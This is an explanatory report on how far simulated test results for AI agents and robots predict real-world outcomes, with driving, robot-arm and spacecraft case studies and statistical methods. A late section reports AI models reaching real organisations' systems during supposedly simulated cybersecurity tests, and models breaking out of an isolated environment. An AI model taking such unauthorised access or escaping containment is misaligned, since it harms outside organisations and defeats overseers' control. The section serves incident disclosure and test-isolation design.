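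The researchers also repeated the light tests in an office and a second home with different equipment. They found no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled effect in 120 trials at the office and 80 at the home. Even if those trials were independent, these results would be compatible with true rates of up to about 3% at the office and 4.5% at the home.

The likely reason is that the switches used in these tests change their record only after the device has confirmed the command, so the record can't change before the device does. At the second home, the researchers also found a reporting method that updated the record 50 to 500 milliseconds before the device changed. Two homes with the same brand of lamp could therefore have different false clearance risks if their software treats confirmation differently.

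The cameras at both sites were too slow to judge effects within a fraction of a second, so those trials ended as no decision. The two sites therefore provide no evidence about the kind of failure that the camera had recorded 42 times in the first home. The researchers also did not test their risk profile there, so the evidence for prediction comes from one home and one task. It is unknown whether any of these numbers would apply to a robot arm or a payment service, but the procedure could if the team can find an instrument that judges the outcome independently.

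### Matched trials in driving

Driving researchers have paired simulated and real runs for years, but they seldom publish both verdicts for each pair. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of how simulated driving differs from real driving. They found direct or matched comparisons in 132, but only eight reported pass/fail rates or how often the automated system had to hand over control. Most measured something else, such as the similarity of camera images or the car's speed. Even quite unrealistic images can leave a verdict unchanged, but a small delay can turn a pass into a failure if the car brakes at the last moment.

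*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) is an early study with a full-size car. The car, a Lincoln running the Apollo driving software, had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers then repeated seven of the simulated cases several times each on a test track, using a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

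| Simulated result | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

The false clearance risk is 1 in 15, or 6.7%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 32%. The researchers also chose the cases to cover different kinds of result, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary driving. In the one false clearance, the car's planning software switched back and forth between yielding and going first, and the car then came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. Two other track runs of the same case were safe, so a single real run could easily have missed the problem.

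The pairs were not perfectly matched either. The platform couldn't start the dummy automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. In one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five track runs. Some differences that look like simulator errors may therefore come from the track setup. The track tests also took eight people half a day to prepare and another half a day to complete about 25 runs, so Fremont and colleagues used simulation to decide what to try on the track.

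A model car makes real runs much cheaper. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16-scale car on an 11 m indoor track and a detailed simulation of both. They tested three lane-keeping programs while disturbing the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and noise, or with patterns designed to mislead the program. They ran each of 321 combinations of program and disturbance for one lap in simulation and one on the track.

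Of 86 combinations that succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the real track, 21 of them because the car left the track and didn't return. That is a false clearance risk of 29%, with an interval of about 20% to 40%. A simulator that is too easy for one kind of disturbance can be too hard for another. When patterns designed to mislead the program were used, the failure was worse in simulation in 16 of 36 cases and never worse on the real track.

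The 29% may not be due to the simulator alone, because Stocco and colleagues trained each program separately for the two environments. The simulated car learned from simulated images and the physical car from real ones. The two runs in each pair therefore used the same design and track, but slightly different agents.

The study also tested a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the real track. The researchers estimated a program's uncertainty by having it predict a steering angle many times, with random parts of the network switched off, and measuring how much the predictions varied. Repeating only the 42 passes with above-median uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 failures. The paper reports that 5% of failures were missed, but that figure is four out of all 86 passes. For a team that skipped the other 44 real tests, the more relevant figure is 9%, because four of those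 44 passes were failures on the real track.

### A newer comparison with the same driving programs

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided the problem of separate training by running the same programs in simulation and on a small real car. One program was modular, with separate parts for detecting obstacles, planning and steering. The other was a single network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The researchers also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while software adds simulated objects to the data from its sensors.

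Three combinations of program and course produced no failures anywhere, in 13 runs per method. The other three produced all the differences.

| Program and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures of the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a turn | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
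| Single network, obstacles on and just after a turn | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Over all 29 runs, the failure rates were fairly similar, at 17% in simulation and 24% on the real car, but no run failed in both. All seven real failures were therefore false clearances, and all five simulated failures were false alarms. Verdict fidelity was 59%, and the false clearance risk was 29%.

Pairing also helped the researchers find a cause. They repeated the modular program's runs but gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles instead of relying on the sensor. The real car then succeeded in all eight runs, as the simulated car had both with the sensor and without it. The planner and steering were therefore good enough for that course. The real failures came from detecting obstacles with a real depth sensor, a task the simulator had made too easy.

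The percentages come from three to eight runs per course, in two indoor rooms with a toy-sized car, so they are weak evidence about full-size vehicles. Mixed reality matched the number of real failures on every course, but it needs the real car and a motion-tracking system for every run. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend it for selected scenarios, such as failures first found in simulation. Retesting only those failures would have exposed the false alarms in the last row of the table, but not the false clearances in the first two rows, because those runs had passed in simulation.

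## Estimating real success rates and deciding on release

After matched trials, a team may have a few dozen real results and thousands of simulated ones. To decide whether to release the agent, the team needs to estimate how often the agent will succeed on the real system and how far off that estimate could be. Both depend on the length of the agent's plans, how many agents the team tried, and how well the paired results agree.

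### How small errors add up over a long plan

A simulator can be nearly accurate for every action and still be very inaccurate for a whole task. The usual measure of the error in one step is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a grasp always works in simulation and works 99% of the time on the real arm, the distance is 0.01.

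Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track what happens to this overlap as a run goes on. If the distance is at most e at every step, each step preserves at least a share 1 − e of the overlap that was left. After H steps, at least (1 − e)^H remains, so the simulated and real success rates can differ by at most

1 − (1 − e)^H.

With e = 0.01 and H = 50, that is 39.5 percentage points, so a simulated success rate of 95% could mean a real rate as low as 55.5%.

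| Largest error per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 points | 4.9 points | 18.1 points |
| 1% | 9.6 points | 39.5 points | 86.6 points |
| 5% | 40.1 points | 92.3 points | Almost 100 points |

Even an ordinary simulator can reach these limits. Suppose every simulated step works, but each real step has a 1% chance of a failure from which the arm can't recover. Over 50 steps, the agent succeeds in 100% of simulated runs and 60.5% of real ones. Lobel and Parr use an example of this kind to prove that their bound is the tightest possible without added assumptions.

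A simpler version adds the errors, which gives 50 × 0.01, or 50 percentage points. This overstates the possible difference because a run that has already diverged from the simulation can't diverge again. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses this version, capped at 100%, and adds a separate term for scoring errors. If the success checker misjudges 4% of simulated runs, the possible difference grows by up to four percentage points.

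The formula requires both runs to start from the same state with the same agent, and the state must include everything that affects the next step, such as a worn gripper pad or an unanswered message. The hardest requirement is that e must hold in every state the agent can reach. When the constructed arm's gripper is 2 cm off-centre, the simulated grasp always works and the real one always misses. The error in that state is 100%, so the formula rules out nothing, even if the average error over ordinary runs is low. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that uses an average error, measured on recorded behaviour, and adds a second term for how far the tested agent's behaviour departs from the recorded behaviour.

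The bound is also a worst case, and many errors don't change whether the task succeeds. For example, a box that lands 1 cm further left is still on the shelf. The bound is useful for showing how much accuracy a long plan demands. To guarantee that simulated and real success rates differ by at most five percentage points over 50 steps, the error per step must stay below about 0.1%. Confirming an error that small would take thousands of trials for every kind of state, so testing whole tasks on the real system usually takes less effort.

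The bound is a close relative of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002 for reinforcement learning. The lemma concerns an agent that collects a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. If the simulator gets the rewards right, the total reward can be wrong by up to

γe / (1 − γ)².

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the run, and the possible error grows with its square. This is because a longer run has more steps at which the simulation can go wrong, and each mistake affects more of the later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the lemma allows an error of 99 out of a possible 100, which is too loose to be of much use. Lobel and Parr's version allows about 50.

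### Why the best agent in simulation disappoints

Teams usually test several versions of an agent, with different models, instructions and settings, and release the one that scores best. This selection makes the winner's score too high, even if the simulator is perfect.

Suppose 20 agents each succeed in exactly 80% of runs, and a team tests each one in 100 runs. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of four points, and the highest will average about 87%, or almost 90% with 100 agents. In a fresh set of runs, the winner will score about 80%. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even when none of the estimates is biased.

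More simulated runs will remove the luck from agents' scores, but not the simulator's own errors. These errors inflate some agents' scores more than others', for instance the score of an agent that grasps carelessly when careless grasping has no consequences in the simulator. Picking the highest score therefore favours agents with inflated scores. Running the chosen agent again in the same simulator repeats the same errors, so only real runs can reveal the inflation.

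Rebuilding the simulator from the same data may not correct an inflated success estimate either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines the use of one predictive model both to choose a policy and to estimate how well it will do. The researchers also scored the policies with new models, fitted to resampled versions of the same data. For one type of model, this left as much bias as before, and for another the bias shrank but was still large. A team that fits two simulators to the same logs should expect some of the same policies to score too well in both.

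Training has the same problem on a larger scale, because a learning algorithm tries many slightly different agents and keeps what scores well. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. They train a controller on many randomly varied simulators, then estimate how much better another controller could do on a new set of variations. If the estimated improvement is large, the first controller has adapted too closely to the variations it trained on, and training continues. The bias shrinks as the number of variations grows. But the method assumes that the real robot falls within the same range of variation, and varying the friction will not correct the constructed arm's attachment rule.

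Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each score towards the average before choosing. Suppose the agents' true success rates vary around 80% with a standard deviation of three points, and chance adds an error to each score with a standard deviation of four points. The team multiplies each score's distance from the average by 3² / (3² + 4²), or 0.36. An agent that scored 87% then has an expected success rate of 80 + 0.36 × 7, or about 82.5%. This is a better forecast than the raw score, but the team has to know how large the errors are, including the simulator's.

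A team may still choose the best agent when simulated scores are wrong. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that the team is certain to do so if that agent's real lead over the runner-up is more than twice the largest error in any agent's score. If scores can be off by 39.5 points, the lead would have to exceed 79 points. Few comparisons could meet that standard, so researchers usually measure whether simulated rankings match real ones.

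### What a correlation shows

Kadian and colleagues, who found navigation agents sliding along simulated walls, also made an early measurement of this kind. They scanned a laboratory in 3D, copied it into Habitat, and ran nine navigation models through the same courses in the real and simulated labs. They calculated the correlation between the models' simulated and real scores. If each model's two scores are plotted as a point, a correlation of 1 means the nine points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they show no linear trend.

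| | Original settings | Adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of scores that reward short paths | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of models in the opposite order on the robot, by path score | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

With the original settings, which a 2019 research competition had used, a higher success rate in simulation was little evidence of better performance on the robot. A few changes to the simulator made it much stronger evidence. However, the researchers chose the new settings because they raised the correlation, so the resulting 0.844 may be too high for the same reason that a winning agent's score is. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only nine models, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.97.

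A high correlation between simulated and real success rates means that the simulator ranks agents in roughly the right order, which helps a team decide which one to develop further. It does not show that the simulated rates are accurate. If a simulator adds 30 percentage points to every agent's success rate, the correlation is 1, but a team that requires 90% in simulation would release an agent that really succeeds 60% of the time. Correlation also depends on which agents are compared. Adding one that fails in both simulation and reality will usually raise the correlation without making the simulator any better at separating two good agents.

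Later work on robot arms has mostly reported rankings too. SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks from 2024, adjusts the simulated robot's movements to match the real robot's and edits the images to look like those from the real camera. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) cite SIMPLER in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* as evidence that simulated rankings of robot policies can match real ones.

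Badithela and colleagues wanted their simulator to predict which scenarios a single policy would fail, so they calculated the correlation across scenarios instead of across policies. It was 0.70 for one policy and 0.59 for another. When they restricted the second policy to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 because the policy hardly ever failed, which left almost nothing to predict. The average scores were still close, at 0.98 in reality and 0.93 in simulation. Correlation can therefore be near zero when the simulated average is fairly accurate, or perfect when that average is far off.

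### Simulators that generate video

Some newer simulators replace the physics engine with a neural network, often called a world model, that takes the current camera image and the agent's action and generates video of what happens next. Developers then don't have to model every object by hand. WorldGym, published in 2025, tests robot arms this way, and Google DeepMind has used its video model Veo to evaluate robot policies. WorldGym reports that its rankings can correlate with real outcomes, but Badithela and colleagues warn that video models still generate events that would not happen in reality and have difficulty reproducing real dynamics.

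Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point to a further weakness in how these models learn. Most of the training data comes from recorded behaviour, such as ordinary human driving, so it includes many cars slowing down for a junction but few swerving towards a barrier. An agent under test may do something no careful driver would, and the simulator was trained on the fewest examples of such actions. If the data includes few crashes, the simulator might show the car passing through the barrier.

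They propose five levels of evidence for such simulators, each of which builds on the one before.

| Level | What the developers have to show | What a verdict is worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stable | Nothing yet |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | Nothing yet |
| L2 | Within stated conditions and a stated length of run, the simulator reacts as the real world does, and it refuses to judge anything else | Valid within those limits |
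| L3 | The developers can tell whether the simulator or the agent caused a failure at or beyond the limits | Still valid only within the limits, but failures outside them are visible |
| L4 | Within the limits, simulated results predict real ones | Counts as evidence that the agent is safe |

Oefinger and colleagues then applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips, divided evenly among eight manoeuvres such as turning or stopping. Each model received a path to follow, and a separate program used the generated video to work out which manoeuvre the car had made and where it had gone.

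| | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video on a standard measure (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The car made the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeded half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looked better than Epona's, but its cars followed commands less well, so a team that chose a simulator by appearance would have picked the one that responded less accurately to the agent. Two models are too few to establish how often this happens, and the comparison wasn't entirely even, because the Vista videos came from an earlier benchmark while the researchers generated the Epona ones themselves. Still, the differences in command-following are large. Vista got two out of three manoeuvres wrong, though both models did respond to commands, since guessing would have produced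 the right manoeuvre only 12.5% of the time.

The last row is less reassuring than it looks because it compares the generated path with the command, and a real car doesn't follow every command exactly. A simulated car that turned perfectly on ice would score well. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the videos against real dynamics, so neither model reached L2. They tested nothing at L3 or L4, and Zhan and colleagues note that the top level hasn't been tried because there are no real results to compare with.

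L4 requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes, but a simulator could meet that requirement and still pass far too many agents. The definition should also require measuring the false clearance risk.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference can use matched trials to correct estimates from a simulator that overestimates success, without changing the simulator. Its developers designed it for cases such as classifying galaxies, where a computer model can label a huge number of images but people can check only a few. Badithela and colleagues applied it to robots, using simulated results as the predictions and real trials as the checks.

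The estimate has two parts:

estimated real success rate = (average of N simulated results) + (average of real minus simulated results in n matched trials).

The first part is precise but may be biased, and the second measures the bias. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so a false clearance adds −1 to the correction, a false alarm adds +1, and an agreement adds 0.

Suppose an agent passes 92% of 1,000 simulated runs. The team also runs 50 other scenarios in both simulation and reality. The agent passes 46 of them in simulation and 39 in reality, with eight false clearances and one false alarm. The correction is (−8 + 1)/50, or −14 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 78%.

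The uncertainty comes from both parts. The variance is 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 for a simulated result and 9/50 − 0.14² = 0.1604 for a matched difference. The standard error is therefore

√(0.0736/1,000 + 0.1604/50) = 0.057, or 5.7 points.

The 50 real results alone also give 78%, with a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22/50), or 5.9 points. Adding the thousand simulated runs reduced the standard error to 5.7 points, about as much as two more real runs would have.

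Now suppose the simulator agrees better with reality. The real results are the same, but there are only two false clearances and one false alarm, and the agent passes 80% of the simulated runs. The estimate is 80 − 2, or 78% again, but the standard error falls to about 3.7 points. Matching that with real runs alone would take about 127 of them.

| | First simulator | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|
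| Simulated pass rate | 92% | 80% |
| Matched verdicts that agree | 41 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Estimated real success rate | 78% | 78% |
| Standard error | 5.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Real runs that would give the same precision | 52 | 127 |

The first simulator is nearly useless for estimating the real success rate, although it agrees with reality 82% of the time. Even with unlimited simulated runs, the standard error would stay at 5.7 points, because it is limited by the 50 matched trials. Simulation helps only if the differences between matched simulated and real results vary less than the real results do. A team can check this with a small pilot before paying for a large simulation campaign.

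Badithela and colleagues tested their version, SureSim, on a robot arm with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. To reduce random disagreement, they averaged the simulated scores over slightly shifted starting positions. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. Each estimate used 60 matched objects or starting positions.

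| Policy and test | Variance of real scores | Variance of matched differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| Trained on seven objects, four starting positions | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| The same policy, three easier positions | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

These savings are useful but smaller than one might hope, given that researchers had carefully matched the simulator to one robot and one table. In the last row, adding the simulated runs made the estimate noisier.

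The method requires the matched scenarios and the additional simulated ones to come from the same population. SureSim's experiment may not have fully met this requirement, because the additional objects came from an online collection. In the second test, the policy averaged 0.820 in simulation on the matched objects and 0.772 on the additional ones, which suggests that the additional ones were harder. The corrected score was about 0.78, although the real trials averaged 0.825, because the correction can remove the simulator's bias but not a difference between the two sets of objects.

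For the same reason, a team can't simply reuse matched trials that it chose because two simulators disagreed or a pass looked doubtful, since those trials would exaggerate the bias. The team has to choose trials at random or weight each one to account for its chance of selection. It also needs fresh matched trials for the agent it finally picks, because the trials used to pick that agent will make it look better than it is.

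Another technique, control variates, gives the simulator less weight when it correlates poorly with reality. This can produce narrower intervals, but in Badithela and colleagues' tests on artificial data, some of them contained the true value less often than they should have. SureSim's intervals were wider, but they contained the true value as often as intended. The standard errors in the worked example are also approximations. With only three disagreements in 50 pairs, the true uncertainty could easily be larger than 3.7 points.

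### What regulators ask for

Rules for simulated evidence focus on whether the simulator is credible for a particular use. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lets manufacturers use simulation if they show that the whole set of simulation tools is credible. They must address what the tools can do, how accurately the tools reproduce real data, whether the data and algorithms are sound, what skills the users need, and whether the tools suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. United Nations guidelines for validating automated driving take much the same approach.

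The original 2008 version of NASA's standard for models and simulations had analysts rate credibility from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including validation against real data, the quality of the inputs and the qualifications of the people involved. The ratings go to whoever makes the decision, to show when a confident-looking result comes from a poorly tested model.

Credibility assessments cover what matched trials miss, such as whether anyone can reproduce the result next year. But a well-documented simulator can still pass agents that fail in the real world, so these assessments should come with measured false clearances wherever real trials are possible. Oefinger and colleagues add that the established procedures assume a physics-based simulator, which engineers can check part by part. A 2024 white paper from an IEEE working group on automated driving mentions world models as an emerging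 technology but, according to Oefinger and colleagues, sets no criteria for accepting their results.

### Setting the release rule

The release decision should account for the uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose a team will release the agent only if it can be 95% confident that the real success rate is above 70%. The usual approximation for the lower limit is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. Both simulators lead to an estimate of 78%, but with different standard errors. With the first simulator, the lower limit is 78 − 1.645 × 5.7, or 68.6%, so the agent stays in testing. With the second, it is about 72%, so the agent meets the requirement.

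An average success rate can hide a rare but serious failure, so the team should set separate limits for dangerous outcomes. A robot arm that drops 5% of its boxes on the floor has the same success rate as one that drops 5% on people. For each property, Zhan and colleagues suggest that the team clear the agent if the real evidence supports the simulated pass, abstain if the evidence is missing or unreliable, and escalate to further review if simulated passes have failed in reality.

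The report behind the decision should let someone else check it. Li and colleagues list five things that current reports on programs for robots and laboratories rarely state:

- the cost of the evaluation
- how much the results vary
- whether the agent could see the judge
- how often the judge is wrong
- how simulated results relate to real ones

The team should set the release rule before the final trials and count every attempt to pass it. An agent that isn't good enough might have a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team makes five attempts, with only unimportant revisions between them, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

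## Learning from failures after deployment

Even a sensible release rule will let through some agents that fail on the real system. Such a failure is harmful, but it also gives the team a real result for a scenario it had only simulated or never tried, usually with a detailed log.

Three spacecraft failures are well documented publicly. The onboard software followed fixed rules and did much less planning than a warehouse robot might, but it still chose each action based on its own estimate of the spacecraft's situation. In each case, the team had to find out whether the simulator was wrong or nobody had run the right test. These problems need different fixes, because a better simulator doesn't help if the team stops the test too early.

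### A lander that calculated a negative altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent its Schiaparelli lander to Mars in 2016 to test a landing for a later mission. On 19 October, the lander hit the ground at about 150 m/s. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), who chaired the inquiry into the crash as ESA's inspector general, reports its findings in *ExoMars 2016*.

The lander's radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. The software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the tilt to get the altitude. It calculated the tilt by adding up the rotation that the gyroscopes measured, so even a brief error in the measured rotation rate made every later altitude wrong.

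1. **14:45:23 (UTC).** The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung under it faster than the gyroscopes could measure. The sensor unit raised a flag to show that it had reached its limit, a condition called saturation.
2. **While the flag was up.** The software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, although it was really swinging back and forth. This made the estimated tilt wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down. The swinging soon died away, but the error remained.
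3. **14:46:19.** The radar switched on and worked correctly. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the software calculated an altitude below the ground.
4. **14:46:46.** A check comparing the radar with the gyroscope-based estimate had failed for more than five seconds. The software used the radar anyway, as its designers had intended, because landing without it was impossible. It never questioned the tilt.
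5. **14:46:49.** The negative altitude met the condition for releasing the parachute. The thrusters then fired for three seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, and the lander fell from about 3.7 km.

The engineers believed that the saturation flag lasted 15 milliseconds. The software would have added only 3 degrees of rotation in that time, at an assumed limit of 200 degrees per second. Reaching 165 degrees at that rate would have taken more than 0.8 seconds.

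Before flight, ESA could check the whole landing only with a simulator that repeated the descent many times under randomly varied conditions. Its parachute model left out sideways movement and the rapid changes in the canopy's area during inflation. The inquiry concluded that the changes in area alone could explain the fast rotation. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the landing with its own, more detailed model, the rotation exceeded the gyroscopes' limit in many runs.

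A separate test bench contained a real sensor unit, but engineers used it only to check the electrical connections and that the readings had the correct sign. They could not feed simulated motion into it. Nobody tested how the delivered unit behaved at saturation or recorded how long its saturation flag stayed on.

ESA's simulations had produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, which was some warning, but nobody investigated what would happen if the worst conditions coincided. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude drop test with a real parachute, but that test might not have helped, because it would have taken place below the speed of sound and the violent motion becomes severe only at around twice that speed.

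The inquiry blamed the parachute model, the handling of saturation, too little analysis of possible failures, and poor control of subcontractors and delivered parts. It also noted that if the saturation flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the lander would probably have landed safely and nobody would have found the other causes. A serious simulator error can therefore go undetected even after a successful real run.

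### A crater rim that looked like a sensor fault

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023. ispace (2023) published its analysis a month later. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned, but it was still about 5 km above the surface when its software estimated an altitude of zero. At 1 m/s, the remaining descent would have taken almost an hour and a half. The lander ran out of fuel and fell.

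On its way to the landing site, the spacecraft had flown over a crater rim with a cliff about 3 km high. The measured altitude correctly rose sharply, but the software's estimate did not. A filter found a larger difference between the two than its designers had expected and treated the sensor as faulty, so the software ignored the altitude measurements from then on.

As on Schiaparelli, the software's estimate was wrong even though the measured distance was right. In both cases, the designers had prepared for a faulty altitude sensor but not for an error in the estimate.

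ispace had chosen a different landing site after completing its main design review in February 2021. It ran numerous landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Its account leaves open whether the simulated terrain lacked the rim or the team simply ran too few scenarios over it.

Fault injection alone could have made the filter look better than it was, because the filter would have passed by rejecting false altitude readings. Testers also needed to check that the software would accept a sudden change that was real.

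### Two errors on one spacecraft

Boeing's Starliner capsule took off without a crew on 20 December 2019, bound for the International Space Station. Its software had two serious errors, which the tests had missed for different reasons.

The first involved the mission clock, which should have started at liftoff. Starliner used the clock directly for only one action, the engine burn that would put it into a stable orbit. *Automated Software for Crewed Spacecraft* (Dempsey, Van Cise and colleagues, 2020) explains that the software had started the clock about 11 hours before launch. After the capsule separated from its rocket, the software calculated that the time for the burn had already passed, so it skipped the burn.

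Flight controllers in Houston sent commands for a manual burn, but radio problems interfered. The capsule reached a stable orbit but had used too much fuel to continue to the station, so it landed two days later.

Boeing had sent the capsule's computers to the rocket's manufacturer for a joint test, according to Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week*. The test simulated the flight only until the capsule separated from the rocket. In Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, programme manager John Mulholland says running the simulation for a few more minutes would have revealed the missed burn.

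Boeing tested the rest of the mission in pieces because one run from launch to docking took more than 25 hours. Each later piece presumably began with the clock set correctly. If so, these tests could not reveal a clock error carried over from an earlier phase.

The second error concerned the service module, which the capsule drops before re-entry. The module's controller needs one map of its thrusters and valves while the spacecraft is joined and another after separation. Boeing had loaded only the first, so the module could have hit the capsule after separation and damaged its heat shield.

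Boeing had tested this part of the mission, but the real controller was in New Mexico for engine tests, so the engineers used a software emulator in its place. The emulator also had the wrong map, so the test did not reveal the error. After the missed burn, the engineers searched the rest of the software for similar problems. The real controller was back in the laboratory by then, so they repeated the separation sequence with it, found the error and sent a correction to the capsule before re-entry.

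### Repairing the simulator or extending the test

| Fault | What the logic assumed | What testing left out | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli's rotation | The lander turns slowly enough for its gyroscopes | Sideways movement and changes in the canopy's area | Wrong simulator |
| Schiaparelli's flag | The flag clears after 15 milliseconds | The real sensor unit at saturation | Test never run |
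| Hakuto-R's filter | A big difference from the estimate means a faulty sensor | The terrain on the new route | Unclear |
| Starliner's clock | The clock started at liftoff | The minutes after separation | Test never run |
| Starliner's thruster map | The controller has the right map | The real controller | Wrong simulator |

A single longer run would have exposed Starliner's clock error, but more runs with Schiaparelli's parachute model would not have revealed the motion it left out. Insufficient testing can also make a model inaccurate. Nobody had measured how long the flag lasted on Schiaparelli's real sensor unit, so nobody could have put the right duration into the simulator.

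If a process is too complicated to model well, a team can test how much disturbance the agent tolerates. For ESA's next Mars lander, Tolker-Nielsen recommends a simple model in which the parachute pulls with an oscillating force of varying strength and direction. Engineers can then find out when the software fails without predicting the exact motion.

Boeing had to fix its emulators and broaden its tests. NASA reported that a joint review team had identified 61 actions in response to the two software errors, including end-to-end tests with emulators close enough to the flight system to reveal problems. The completed review made 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation, according to Universe Today's *NASA has a Pretty Big Checklist for Boeing to Fix on Starliner*. Before the second uncrewed flight, engineers rehearsed the mission in a five-day simulation, SciTechDaily reported.

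### Tests that reached real systems

Mismatch can also occur when an agent acts on real systems during a test that was supposed to be simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of the models' cybersecurity skills.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, a common type of security test. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment was connected to the internet, which Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner.

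Here the testers told the agents that real systems were simulated, which is the reverse of an agent recognising a test. An agent's own caution is a poor safeguard when the agent has been told that its actions can't affect anyone.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment, a disclosure that prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic's failure was different because its test environment already had a connection.

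Anthropic began its review and suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. By the next day, it had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the organisations and the testing partner on 27 July, and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access and found the three incidents in six of those runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how often an agent will reach real systems when a connection is open. If only 1,000 of the runs had an open connection, the rate among them would be 0.6%.

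Testers can check the assumption that the environment is isolated without relying on the agent. Before each run, a small program inside the environment could try to contact a server that the testers own, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. The program should keep checking during the run, because someone can change a network setting after the run starts.

### Why failure reports give no rates

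The spacecraft cases are public because something went wrong. Nobody has counted the missions that flew with similar flaws and succeeded, as Schiaparelli probably would have if its flag had stayed set for less time. Five faults on three spacecraft can't show how often simulated landings mislead engineers, or whether wrong simulators cause more trouble than missing tests.

Even a large collection of failures could mislead without successes for comparison. If 40 of 50 failed missions had skipped an end-to-end test, and 80% of successful missions had skipped it too, there would be no evidence in these figures that skipping the test made failure more likely.

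Mulholland was right that a few more minutes of simulation would have revealed the clock error, but this is easier to see in hindsight. Before launch, Boeing had many tests it could have extended and no indication that this one was the most important.

Who investigates also matters. ESA appointed an independent board, while ispace analysed its own failure. Universe Today notes that the full list of Starliner recommendations is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how well Boeing carried them out. Reports like these still show how a failure can happen, and testers can add its conditions to the next set of tests.

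### Checking assumptions while the agent works

A runtime monitor is a program that checks, while the agent is working, whether an assumption made in testing still holds. If it doesn't, the test results no longer apply, and the agent may need to stop or switch to a backup plan.

Tolker-Nielsen recommends several such checks for future landers:

- The altitude cannot be negative.
- The altitude cannot fall from 3.7 km to below zero in one second.
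- The vertical acceleration during the final descent cannot exceed gravity.
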